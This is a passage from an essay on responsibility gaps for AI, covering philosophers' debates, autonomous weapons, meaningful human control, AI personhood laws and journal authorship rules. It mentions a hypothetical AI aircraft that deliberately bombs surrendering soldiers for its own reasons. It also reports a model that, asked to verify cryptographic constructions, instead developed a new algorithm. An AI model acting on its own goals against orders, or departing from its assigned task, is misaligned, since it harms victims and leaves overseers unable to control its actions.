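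Nyholm illustrates this with an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to step in with orders. The adult is still responsible. Nyholm thinks the same is true of a person who supervises a self-driving car, or of a manufacturer that monitors its cars and updates their software. On this view there are fewer responsibility gaps than writers like Matthias fear, because a machine that seems to act alone usually has a responsible partner.

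Sebastian Köhler, another philosopher, agrees that people supervise these machines but denies that people and machines act together. He relies on Michael Bratman's account of shared action, which he considers the most favourable to Nyholm. For two parties to drive home together, each must intend that they do so together, their plans must fit, and both must know all this about each other. A self-driving car can do its job without meeting these conditions, because the passenger intends to use the car to get home and the car only has to reach the address.

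Köhler concludes that the car is an instrument, even if it is also an agent. People already use agents as instruments when they work with police dogs. The trainer has to train the dog well, check the results and warn handlers of the risks. The handler must not use the dog where it is likely to hurt bystanders. Köhler thinks people who make and use AI have similar duties, and that these should be stricter, because a developer has more control over a system than a breeder has over a dog. The system's unpredictability is no excuse, since it is reckless to send an armed robot into battle with no idea of what it will do.

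His account suits self-driving cars better than it suits some newer agents. The rota agent might ask a manager which shifts matter most, propose a draft, and revise it when the manager changes the budget. Their plans then fit together roughly as Bratman describes, although it is unclear whether the agent intends anything that the two of them do together. But proving that AI agents can be partners would not show that they can be blameworthy, because the child in the bank robbery is the adult's partner and we still don't hold the child responsible.

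The more important disagreement, between Köhler and List, concerns harm that happens even though everyone took proper care. Köhler calls this an accident and thinks it is right to blame nobody. List, who accepts Himmelreich's definition, could count it as a responsibility gap. A well-trained police dog that unexpectedly bites a passer-by also fits that definition, since a dog is a simple kind of agent and a person who did the same would be to blame. Yet few people feel that blame for the bite is missing. List notes that the definition covers animals, but sets the matter aside, remarking that some gaps are less worrying than others. If people can accept such gaps when dogs cause them, he needs to explain why AI is different. The most likely explanation is scale, since an AI system can make decisions about thousands of people that only officials or managers used to make.

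### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Some objections, including one about punishment, would apply even to an AI system that met all of List's conditions. When a robot kills someone, people may want whoever did it to suffer, but there may be nobody it would be just to punish. In 2016 John Danaher named this a retribution gap. According to Gogoshin (2024) in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Danaher is concerned that the public looks to the law to manage its desire for retribution and may lose trust in the law if it cannot do so.

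Gogoshin discusses two replies to Danaher's worry. Kraaijeveld tries to debunk the intuitions behind retribution, which would mean that nothing of value is lost if they go unsatisfied. Gogoshin is not sure that this addresses the worry, and it seems not to, because people may lose trust in the courts whether or not their desire for retribution is reasonable. Königs argues that penalties meant to prevent future harm can also satisfy the public's desire for justice, but this is a claim about how people would react and could be false. Gogoshin goes further than either, arguing that practices of blame were badly flawed before AI and that the goods they are supposed to secure, such as responsible behaviour, do not depend on them.

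The comparison with companies only partly helps List here. A company cannot suffer, but courts can still fine it and regulators can withdraw its licence. These penalties work because the people who own and run the company care about their money and their jobs. Nobody inside the rota agent cares about anything in this way. The care company could delete the agent or have it retrained, which might prevent another night like the one in March, but that would be more a repair than a punishment. So the objection gives a good reason to aim penalties at people and companies. It does not show that an AI system could never deserve blame, because the dead can deserve blame even though nobody can punish them.

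### Money and scapegoats

A further objection is that an AI system owns nothing and so cannot compensate anyone. List responds that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself, or some legal representative, is fit to be held responsible and has the backing of assets, guarantees or insurance. Where nobody can build a system that is fit to be held responsible, he suggests strict liability for the AI's owners or operators.

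Da Silva replies in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because such AI is hard to build and regulators have other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring liability to a group fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. If there are, the transfer itself seems to contribute little to filling the gap.

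Another, simpler problem with giving an AI system its own funds is that somebody else has to provide them. Say the care company sets aside £500,000 for its rota agent, and a court awards the injured woman £800,000. If the company must pay the remaining £300,000, it is liable as usual, and the agent's separate liability adds only a guaranteed fund, which an insurance policy could also provide. If the company doesn't have to pay, the woman doesn't receive that £300,000.

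Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had this second outcome in mind when they argued in 2017 against making AI systems legal persons. They feared that people would use such systems to shield themselves from liability. They cited as a precedent the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to steady the price of tin and which ran out of money in 1985. English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person, and its creditors could not recover what it owed from the governments behind it. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, as the tribunal understood it, would have shielded the airline the same way.

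List answers that legal personhood for AI would absolve nobody, just as the legal personhood of companies does not absolve directors, managers or employees of what they personally did. This seems morally right, since a manager who approves a dangerous rota is no less to blame because the software is also to blame. But it is too optimistic about the law. One of the main reasons to set up a company is to protect its investors from its debts, and an electronic person could protect its makers in a similar way unless the law provided a way to hold them liable.

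People may also shift blame from one agent to another, regardless of the law. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that the more people blamed one of two agents for a harm, the less they blamed the other, whether it was a human or a machine.

A proposal from 2025 would give AI systems duties without blaming them. EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* describes the work of Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at that university. Noh accepts that AI systems do not meet the usual conditions for blame, and neither do developers and users who could not foresee the harm. He therefore turns to Floridi's idea that people have a duty to monitor AI systems and correct or delete them. Noh holds that an AI system shares this duty if it is autonomous enough, so both people and AI must correct errors, even those nobody intended or expected.

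This is role responsibility, a sensible way to divide up work. The rota agent could have the task of comparing its rotas with the record of falls, and of stopping and alerting a manager if falls rise on thinly staffed nights. But someone has to build that check and make sure it runs. If the agent failed to do the check, the care company would have to ask which person should have noticed, because on Noh's own view blaming the agent would be pointless.

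### Electronic persons

Lawmakers have considered whether to give AI systems a legal status like that of companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore a special status for robots in the long run, under which at least the most sophisticated ones might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters said this would put robots on a par with companies, so that each robot could have its own insurance and be liable for damage, but would not give them human rights or let them marry.

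In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission opposing the proposal. One of the critics, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, accused manufacturers of trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. The Commission did not take up the idea. The Parliament abandoned it too in 2020, when it passed a resolution on civil liability asking that the law make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

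Several American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids any government body in the state to recognise AI, land, plants, bodies of water or the weather, among other things, as legal persons. These lists suggest that the legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature as about AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 dealt only with AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or running companies, and make their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause.

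List would probably not object to the present effect of these laws. He thinks an AI system should have legal personhood only if this serves the interests of people and other beings who matter in their own right, and he suspects that it does not while AI systems have limited autonomy. But his answer could change as AI improves, whereas the laws apply to any AI system, however capable, until a legislature amends them.

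None of these laws prevents what Storrs-Fox proposes. If a care company in Idaho gave half its management jobs to AI agents, it would still be a company, so a court could fine it and its residents' families could sue it.

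## Autonomous weapons and the claim that nobody is responsible

If an AI agent's staff rota results in a care-home resident being left on the floor all night, a court can fine the care company without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. The law on war crimes, by contrast, is aimed at punishing individuals. Philosophers have therefore argued about responsibility gaps most fiercely over weapons, although the first examples involved lifts and robot pets.

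### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the rule that people are responsible only for what they control. He argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and whoever switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is, because users don't expect candles to explode.

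No manual can describe what a learning machine will do. According to Matthias, its programmers lose control of it in stages. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can find and correct any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read, so its makers can only test it and watch the results. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error in use. Making mistakes is part of how they learn, so a better programmer could not have removed those mistakes in advance.

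One of Matthias's examples is an office tower with lifts that adapt to the movements of the people inside. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the lifts had changed their own settings. Matthias therefore thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He raises the same doubt about a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

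The argument depends on what the maker has to foresee. Matthias considers a maker that knows 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A firm that knows one in a thousand of its kettles will catch fire cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know which one. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

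His point about learning in use also applies to fewer systems than he expected. Developers usually fix the weights of a large language model before releasing it, so they can test the exact version that people will use. But they cannot read the weights, and no set of tests covers every situation.

Matthias thinks that society must either give up learning machines or face a responsibility gap, and that giving them up is not realistic.

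### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that armies should give up autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI bombs them deliberately, for reasons such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners or avenging other robots that were destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

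Sparrow's argument has five premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, because they could neither predict nor control it.
3. The commander who sends the weapon into action is not responsible, because the order does not determine what the weapon chooses to do.
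4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.

It follows that armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the requirement that someone be responsible as the least respect we owe an enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that wars produce accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make this the typical case. He thinks the same objection explains part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since the person who lays a mine doesn't decide whom it will kill.

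Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army takes over the responsibility by using it anyway. Second, a weapon that learns may act more on its experience than on its original program. The warning would not excuse negligent programmers, and Sparrow agrees that they are responsible.

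The argument depends most on its premise about the commander. Someone who orders an attack knows that the weapon is fallible and could have used another one, so she is the obvious person to hold responsible. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. But he thinks the comparison fails once weapons really choose their own targets, because nobody else is responsible for what an agent does when it acts autonomously, and so it would be unfair to punish the commander.

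Sparrow compares these weapons with child soldiers. A commander does not fully control a child's decisions, and the child does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow concludes that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible. This is hard to believe. If a militia leader gives rifles to twelve-year-olds and they massacre a village, most people would blame him for the massacre as well as for recruiting them, and his inability to control them would make it worse.

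### Commanders and the risks they take

Suppose a colonel sends out a drone that searches 30 square kilometres of farmland for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds. The drone destroys a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes and kills the two men inside. The colonel had read the report of trials in which the drone mistook one civilian vehicle in 400 for a launcher.

The colonel chose where to release the drone and for how long, though she did not choose the lorry. Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander exercises enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for the harm it does. The colonel's blame would then depend on the risk she took. If it was harvest time and she could expect 800 civilian vehicles to cross the area, she should have expected the drone to attack about two of them. If the army had evacuated the area and the launchers were shelling a town, releasing the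 drone may have been the right decision, even though one lorry had slipped through.

Sparrow replies that this treats a "smart" weapon as merely unpredictable. Armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably, so autonomy must mean more than unpredictability. He takes it to involve a real ability to choose, but admits that the nature of this ability must remain "somewhat mysterious". That is a weak basis for excusing the colonel. If the drone finds launchers more reliably than artillery would, the colonel has more influence over who dies, and it is unclear why how the drone chooses should cancel her responsibility.

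Military law also conflicts with the principle that an agent's autonomy relieves everyone else of responsibility. *AI Enabled Weapons* (Jenks and Roff, 2022) describes the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' foreseeable violations, even without evidence that the commanders shared the guilty state of mind. For example, a commander can be guilty when a soldier murders prisoners, even though the soldier is fully autonomous.

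A defender of Sparrow could answer that the commander is guilty of failing to prevent the murders, while the soldier is guilty of the murders themselves. If a robot took the soldier's place, we could still blame the commander for her failure, but nobody for murder. Jenks and Roff themselves think the doctrine will have to change to deal with AI.

So a responsibility gap remains where the commander took a reasonable risk, or where the weapon did something that nobody had cause to expect. Sparrow's vengeful aircraft might be an example, although an air force would be careless to field a machine capable of wanting revenge without finding out whether it would act on that wish. This gap is much too small to support Sparrow's argument, which applies to a weapon only if nobody is responsible for the deaths it typically causes. Most of a drone's mistakes will be of a kind that its trials revealed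 or should have revealed.

A commander may also be to blame for not using an autonomous weapon. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that officers are not innocent if they choose a familiar method over a more precise AI system and the familiar method kills people who would have survived had the system been used. But the paper also describes the AI system as less proven, so an officer can reasonably doubt that it is more precise.

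### Accepting responsibility before or after the harm

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to simply assign a commander responsibility for a robot's choices. They propose that someone of high rank, such as a general or a president, should voluntarily accept responsibility before the robots go into action. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In return for the prestige of the office, its holder agrees to take the blame and punishment, as well as any praise, for whatever the robots do. If nobody will agree to this, they argue, the army should not use the robots.

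Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse autonomous weapons, and they admit that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair. A ship's captain already accepts, when she takes command, that others may blame her for what her officers do, even if she did nothing to cause it. The arrangement would also give a general a strong motive to have the robots tested.

But a person who consents usually gives up a claim of their own. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts a risk to herself, and cannot complain later that a careful surgeon wronged her by operating. The widow of the man in the lorry has not agreed to anything. A general's signature gives the army grounds to dismiss him, but it cannot make it true that he wronged her.

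In earlier work on autonomous weapons, Kiener argued that people in a suitable position can make themselves responsible, in the sense of answerable, by declaring that they are. He rejects the idea that a declaration could make anyone blameworthy. The general deserves blame if he was careless, whether or not he signed anything. If he was careful, he has done nothing to be blamed for, and saying that he is willing to be blamed does not change this. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal is closer to Pettit's final accountability. It ensures that somebody will resign or go to prison, but it does not reduce the gap in blame.

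A declaration of answerability has a more modest effect. Kiener compares it with a promise, which creates a duty that did not exist until someone chose to take it on. The colonel could visit the families of the two men and tell them that this was her operation and that she would answer for it. She would then owe them an explanation and probably an apology, and would have to help prevent another such attack. Kiener thinks this matters because the families have an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in receiving one. Only someone involved in making or using the weapon can take on this duty, since a stranger's declaration would mean nothing to the families and might insult them.

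An obvious weakness is that people may not declare themselves answerable. Kiener thinks that doing so can be a moral duty when the harm is severe and nobody else can do it, and that armies could make it a condition of holding certain posts. This would leave few cases in which nobody was answerable. He accepts that it would not narrow the gap in blame.

An advance commitment can be limited to specific actions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people could use a contract drawn up beforehand to authorise an autonomous system's actions in situations that will unfold too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise. The colonel might, for example, authorise attacks on vehicles north of the river after dark. If it turned out that farmers drove home through that area every evening, she would have to answer for a specific decision that she had made and could have checked.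 Such a contract would help to establish who was at fault, unlike a general's promise to take the blame for everything.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener has since argued that no declaration is needed. Like his blameless lorry driver, everyone who contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it must answer for it. Here that means the colonel, the programmers who taught the drone to recognise launchers, the testers, and whoever decided that an error rate of one in 400 was acceptable. A team whose backup targeting program would have made the same mistake but was never used is not answerable, because the team did not contribute to the harm.

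Kiener thinks that having so many responsible people is itself a problem. The families cannot question hundreds of people, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. He now thinks declarations are useful mainly because they solve this problem. If the colonel volunteers to answer, the families can question her without treating her unfairly.

There may still be nobody who is blameworthy. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, those who believe in the gap must explain why anyone needs blame as well. This seems right in the case of the lorry. If everyone took proper care, the families can reasonably want the truth, an apology, compensation and a better drone, but it is hard to see what they would gain from blaming somebody who had done nothing wrong.

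His reply is less satisfying when the victims are surrendering soldiers, because their deaths look like murder rather than an accident. Oimann and Tollon list, among the main responses to the gap, the view that such cases are accidents and the desire for retribution is misguided. Whether that is right depends on how much of an agent the aircraft is. If it is not a moral agent, it is no more a murderer than a landslide is, and the demand to blame someone for murder is mistaken. If it is enough of an agent to commit murder, it may also be enough of one to deserve blame, which puts in doubt the premise that the weapon cannot be blamed. Sparrow's argument requires the aircraft to be enough of an agent to commit murder but not enough of one to deserve blame.

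### Old gaps and welcome gaps

Some philosophers, including Peter Königs as Champagne (2025) reports, accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters. Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that such gaps are both old and harmless. An example in Matthias supports the claim that they are old. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes and a sandstorm blocking the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. He does not find this troubling, so he needs to explain why the same gap should trouble us when the vehicle steers itself.

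The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point about war. When a soldier kills civilians through an honest mistake, the law treats the deaths as an accident, not a crime. Heller concludes that the accountability gaps autonomous weapons create are a concern only if they are larger than those human armies already leave. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, agrees that a gap already exists but denies that we should accept it as inevitable, or that anyone can cleanly compare the two kinds of warfare.

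The reply is right that an existing injustice does not justify another. But Heller's comparison is relevant to Sparrow's argument, because Sparrow also tolerates occasional accidents and objects only to weapons that make blameless killing typical. Settling the matter would require knowing how often drones and soldiers kill the wrong people and how often a person was at fault, which is hard to find out, especially during a war.

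Whether a responsibility gap is harmless depends on what victims can get when nobody can be blamed. A tenant hurt by a faulty lift can usually get an explanation and claim on the owner's insurance. The families of the men in the lorry may not even be able to find out which army's drone it was. Having nobody to blame is a small part of their problem, and an independent investigation would help them more than a theory of blame.

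Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps. He considers choices where every option breaks a serious obligation, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Some people persuade themselves that such a choice was not tragic. Others pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Danaher thinks that handing the choice to a machine can spare everyone the burden, if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result. He claims this only for some choices, and warns that some systems would make the burden heavier.

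Killing soldiers who are surrendering is not a tragic choice in this sense, because no obligation weighs in favour of it. Danaher's argument fits air defence better. Suppose one missile is heading for a hospital and another for a block of flats, and there is time to stop only one. An officer might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. But somebody must have set the machine's ranking of hospitals and homes, or decided to let it work out its own. That person made the tragic choice in a general form months earlier, with time to think, and can be asked to defend it. The responsibility gap that Danaher welcomes may therefore be smaller than he hopes.

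### Meaningful human control

Nearly all these replies are more convincing when people keep some control over the weapon, and much of the policy debate is about how much control is enough, which is usually called "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for it, tracking and tracing. Danaher mentions both among the ways others hope to close responsibility gaps.

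A weapon passes the tracking test if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The colonel has a reason to destroy launchers, and reasons not to if the crew surrenders or a school bus stops beside them. If the drone attacks in the first situation and holds its fire in the other two, it tracks her reasons, even if nobody is watching. A landmine fails because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The army can test a weapon whose inner workings it can't inspect by staging such situations on a range, although it can never stage every situation the weapon might encounter.

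The tracing test requires that someone involved in designing or using the weapon understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible. Suppose the engineers know that the drone confuses pipes with rockets, but not that the army will use it over farmland. The colonel knows it will be used there, but nobody has told her about the error. Together they have the information needed to foresee the danger, but the drone fails the test because no single person has all of it.

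Requiring a human to approve each attack does not guarantee that either test is met. Sparrow describes research on displays for fighter pilots, in which a computer interprets the radar data and shows other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the computer for the facts. Sparrow also expects armies to come under pressure to stop requiring human approval. Air combat is becoming too fast for people to follow, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a human operator. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, others will have a strong incentive to build them too.

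The two tests leave some problems. People's reasons conflict, and a weapon that tracked only the colonel's reasons would help her commit a war crime if she wanted to. Designers therefore have to decide whose reasons count, and the law's should presumably come before hers. Matthias's worry also applies if a weapon keeps learning after its trials, because the person who understood it then may not understand it a few months later. An army could prevent this by switching off learning during missions and repeating the trials after every update.

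A weapon can also pass both tests and still kill the wrong people through bad luck, in which case nobody is to blame. The tests provide a standard to apply before anyone uses the weapon. An army that fields a drone whose effects no one understands is at fault for that decision, whatever the drone then does. Without such a standard, blame may fall on whoever was nominally supervising, as it can on the driver of a partly automated car.

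### What armed forces and governments accept

Armed forces generally deny that there is a responsibility gap. According to *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, they often say that responsibility always rests with those in command, whether a person, a machine or a team of both carried out the order. States can give commanders this role responsibility, but a commander will not necessarily deserve blame each time something goes wrong.

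The *Responsible AI Symposium* from West Point's Lieber Institute finds that an ethical principle on responsibility for AI leaves the legal standard for commanders unchanged. For violations of the law of armed conflict in general, however, the principle seems stricter when AI plays a part, because it appears to remove the allowance that the law makes for uncertainty about outcomes in the confusion of war. A gunner who mistook the pipes for rockets through his binoculars might then have an excuse that the colonel lacked. This would be hard to justify if the drone made fewer such mistakes than gunners do.

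The main international statement on autonomous weapons is a set of eleven guiding principles, not legally binding, that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This principle rules out a defence like the one the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that the machine is answerable for itself, but it does not specify which human is responsible or what to do when no human was at fault.

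The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every attack, so the colonel could satisfy this requirement by judging carefully when and where to release the drone. The directive also requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

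Talks on new rules have moved slowly. In 2023 the members of the UN convention asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and to report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold its own consultations.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026 (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. It would be broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima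 in November 2024, which the White House put in writing and which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if both governments keep to the new agreement, its requirement is weak, because a pilot who fires at whatever the computer has marked as an enemy is involved in the decision.

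## The rule that an AI cannot be the author of a paper

Academic journals decided who is responsible for AI's work much faster than governments have for weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 at least four articles had listed it as a co-author, according to Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023). Within months, the bodies whose rules many journals follow had forbidden this.

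### The rule and the reason for it

Nature and its sister journals announced in January 2023 that they would not accept a large language model as an author. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) quotes their explanation that authorship brings accountability and "AI tools cannot take such responsibility". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) gave the same reason in February and added that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity. COPE also made human authors fully responsible for anything an AI tool contributes to their paper.

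The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) explains in more detail what an author has to do. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have:

1. contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the paper or reviewed it critically;
3. approved the final version;
4. agreed to be accountable for all of it, which means making sure that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

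Authors should also know which colleagues are responsible for the other parts, and have confidence in those colleagues' integrity.

ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. *Use of AI by Authors* now says that chatbots and similar tools "should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible" for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It concludes that "humans are responsible" for any submitted material produced with AI.

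### Human authors who cannot answer for everything

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks this reasoning would also rule out many human authors. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024), he agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but points out that many of them cannot either. Suppose 40 hospitals test a heart drug. The statistician cannot tell whether patients in Lagos really took their pills, and the cardiologist in Lagos cannot tell whether the statistical model was sound. Each relies on the other, and perhaps nobody understands the whole study well enough to vouch for it. Teams can be even larger in physics, where a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors.

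Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a requirement for authorship, but then they might have to accept some current AI systems as authors. They could enforce the requirement strictly, which would disqualify a great many people as well as AI. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would fit what scientists do now and still exclude AI.

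He also considers a weaker reading of the ICMJE's fourth criterion, under which authors need not vouch for everything themselves but must make sure that someone investigates any problem. He rejects this reading as too easy to satisfy, since an administrator with no part in the research could do it. But an author has to meet all four criteria, and the administrator would fail the first. The weaker reading is also closer to the committee's wording. Under it, the cardiologist in Lagos can be an author in good conscience, provided she would help find out what went wrong if a reader questioned the statistics.

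Some journals list a researcher who died before publication as an author, usually after contacting the family. That researcher cannot approve the final version or answer questions, so the surviving authors do both. The inability to answer questions therefore cannot be the whole reason for excluding AI from authorship. The difference may be that the researcher once had the duties of an author and could have been to blame for neglecting them.

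### A fact about AI and a duty for people

The ICMJE's argument is missing a step at "therefore." If a chatbot cannot be responsible for a reference it invented, then either a human is responsible or nobody is. The committee rules out the second possibility by giving authors a duty to check. This is role responsibility, and it makes blame easier to assign afterwards, because an author who never looked up the invented reference has failed to do something she agreed to do. If she checked carefully and still missed a subtle error, she would have to explain and correct it, but she might not deserve blame.

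The rule therefore combines a claim about what AI can do with an instruction to people, and only the claim could become false. Springer Nature's policies contain both. An older page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, states that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria", which allows that a later model might satisfy them. A summary from August 2026, *Springer Nature Journal Policies*, lists assigning authorship or accountability to AI among the things the publisher does not permit, and does not qualify this with "currently".

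The claim that an AI cannot explain its work is weaker than it was in 2023. An AI agent with access to a study's data can reply to a reader's question, repeat the analysis, find a mistake and draft a correction, which is more than some human co-authors could do. But it still has no career or reputation to lose, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time a reader writes in. No one can hold it to an agreement to be accountable, even though anyone can prompt it to make one. This lack of accountability is a better reason for the rule than an inability to explain the work.

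### The authors of a proof they did not discover

In October 2026 the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, a paper whose central idea came from an AI. It concerns two old problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent, and researchers had built a large body of theory on the assumption that nobody could. The paper lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which is a tiny gain but refutes the assumption for both problems.

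An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of the company's model Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the new algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. In September, Anthropic showed the algorithm to the two authors under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. The authors simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. On the first page, they credit Claude with the discovery and "take full responsibility for this paper".

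The proof that Alman and Vassilevska Williams received reinvented steps that they could have cited, omitted many references, and gave only a method that relied on random choices. The published version cites the earlier work and needs no random choices for the main results. If it had overlooked a paper that already contained one of its ideas, the writer of that paper could rightly complain to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, and they could not blame Claude, just as Air Canada could not blame its chatbot. Accepting responsibility also means more in their case than when a general promises to take the blame for whatever a robot does, because they reworked the proof until they could explain it themselves.

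The experts Anthropic approached cannot answer for everything that led to the paper. They did not take part in the session in which Claude found the algorithm, and it was Anthropic that chose to approach them rather than other experts, which angered some of their colleagues. Anthropic has to answer for both, but it is not listed as an author.

### What a proof checker takes over

After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, and it doesn't matter that nobody knows how the AI came up with the idea. Few other fields have anything like this. A doctor cannot run a program that certifies an AI's diagnosis, and people would still have to trust the pills in Lagos however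 good the software was.

Lean checks only the version of a theorem that someone has written in Lean's language. Suppose a definition of "network" mistakenly required every road to be both longer and shorter than a mile. No network could meet the definition, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about "every network". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns about translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. A person can check the translation by reading the definitions and the final statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof, but they have to know what the theorem was supposed to mean.

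Someone also has to compare what Lean checked with what the paper claims. For the 3SUM paper, the list of verified theorems includes the main results for whole numbers and everything they rely on. It does not include the versions for arbitrary real numbers or the refutation of three related conjectures, whose connection to the main results the human authors worked out themselves. Readers have to rely on Alman and Vassilevska Williams for these parts, as they would in a paper without machine-checked proofs.

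AI can also compare a printed proof with the version that was checked. Later in October, Anthropic released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, citing the company's own paper, that copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it, and that AI models judged whether it matched the printed version. If the two versions had differed, a model prone to the same errors as the one that wrote the proof might have missed the difference, and whoever published the paper would have had to answer for relying on that model.

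For mathematicians, the Leiden Declaration leaves responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors". That is sensible if it means they must make sure the right theorem has a sound proof, but it would be excessive to require them to check by hand every line that Lean has already checked.

### Less credit, but no less blame

Under the Leiden Declaration, neither credit nor responsibility should go to automated systems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams accept responsibility for the paper but give Claude the credit for the discovery. This departs from the declaration, but it seems more honest than leaving Claude out, which would have suggested that they found the algorithm themselves.

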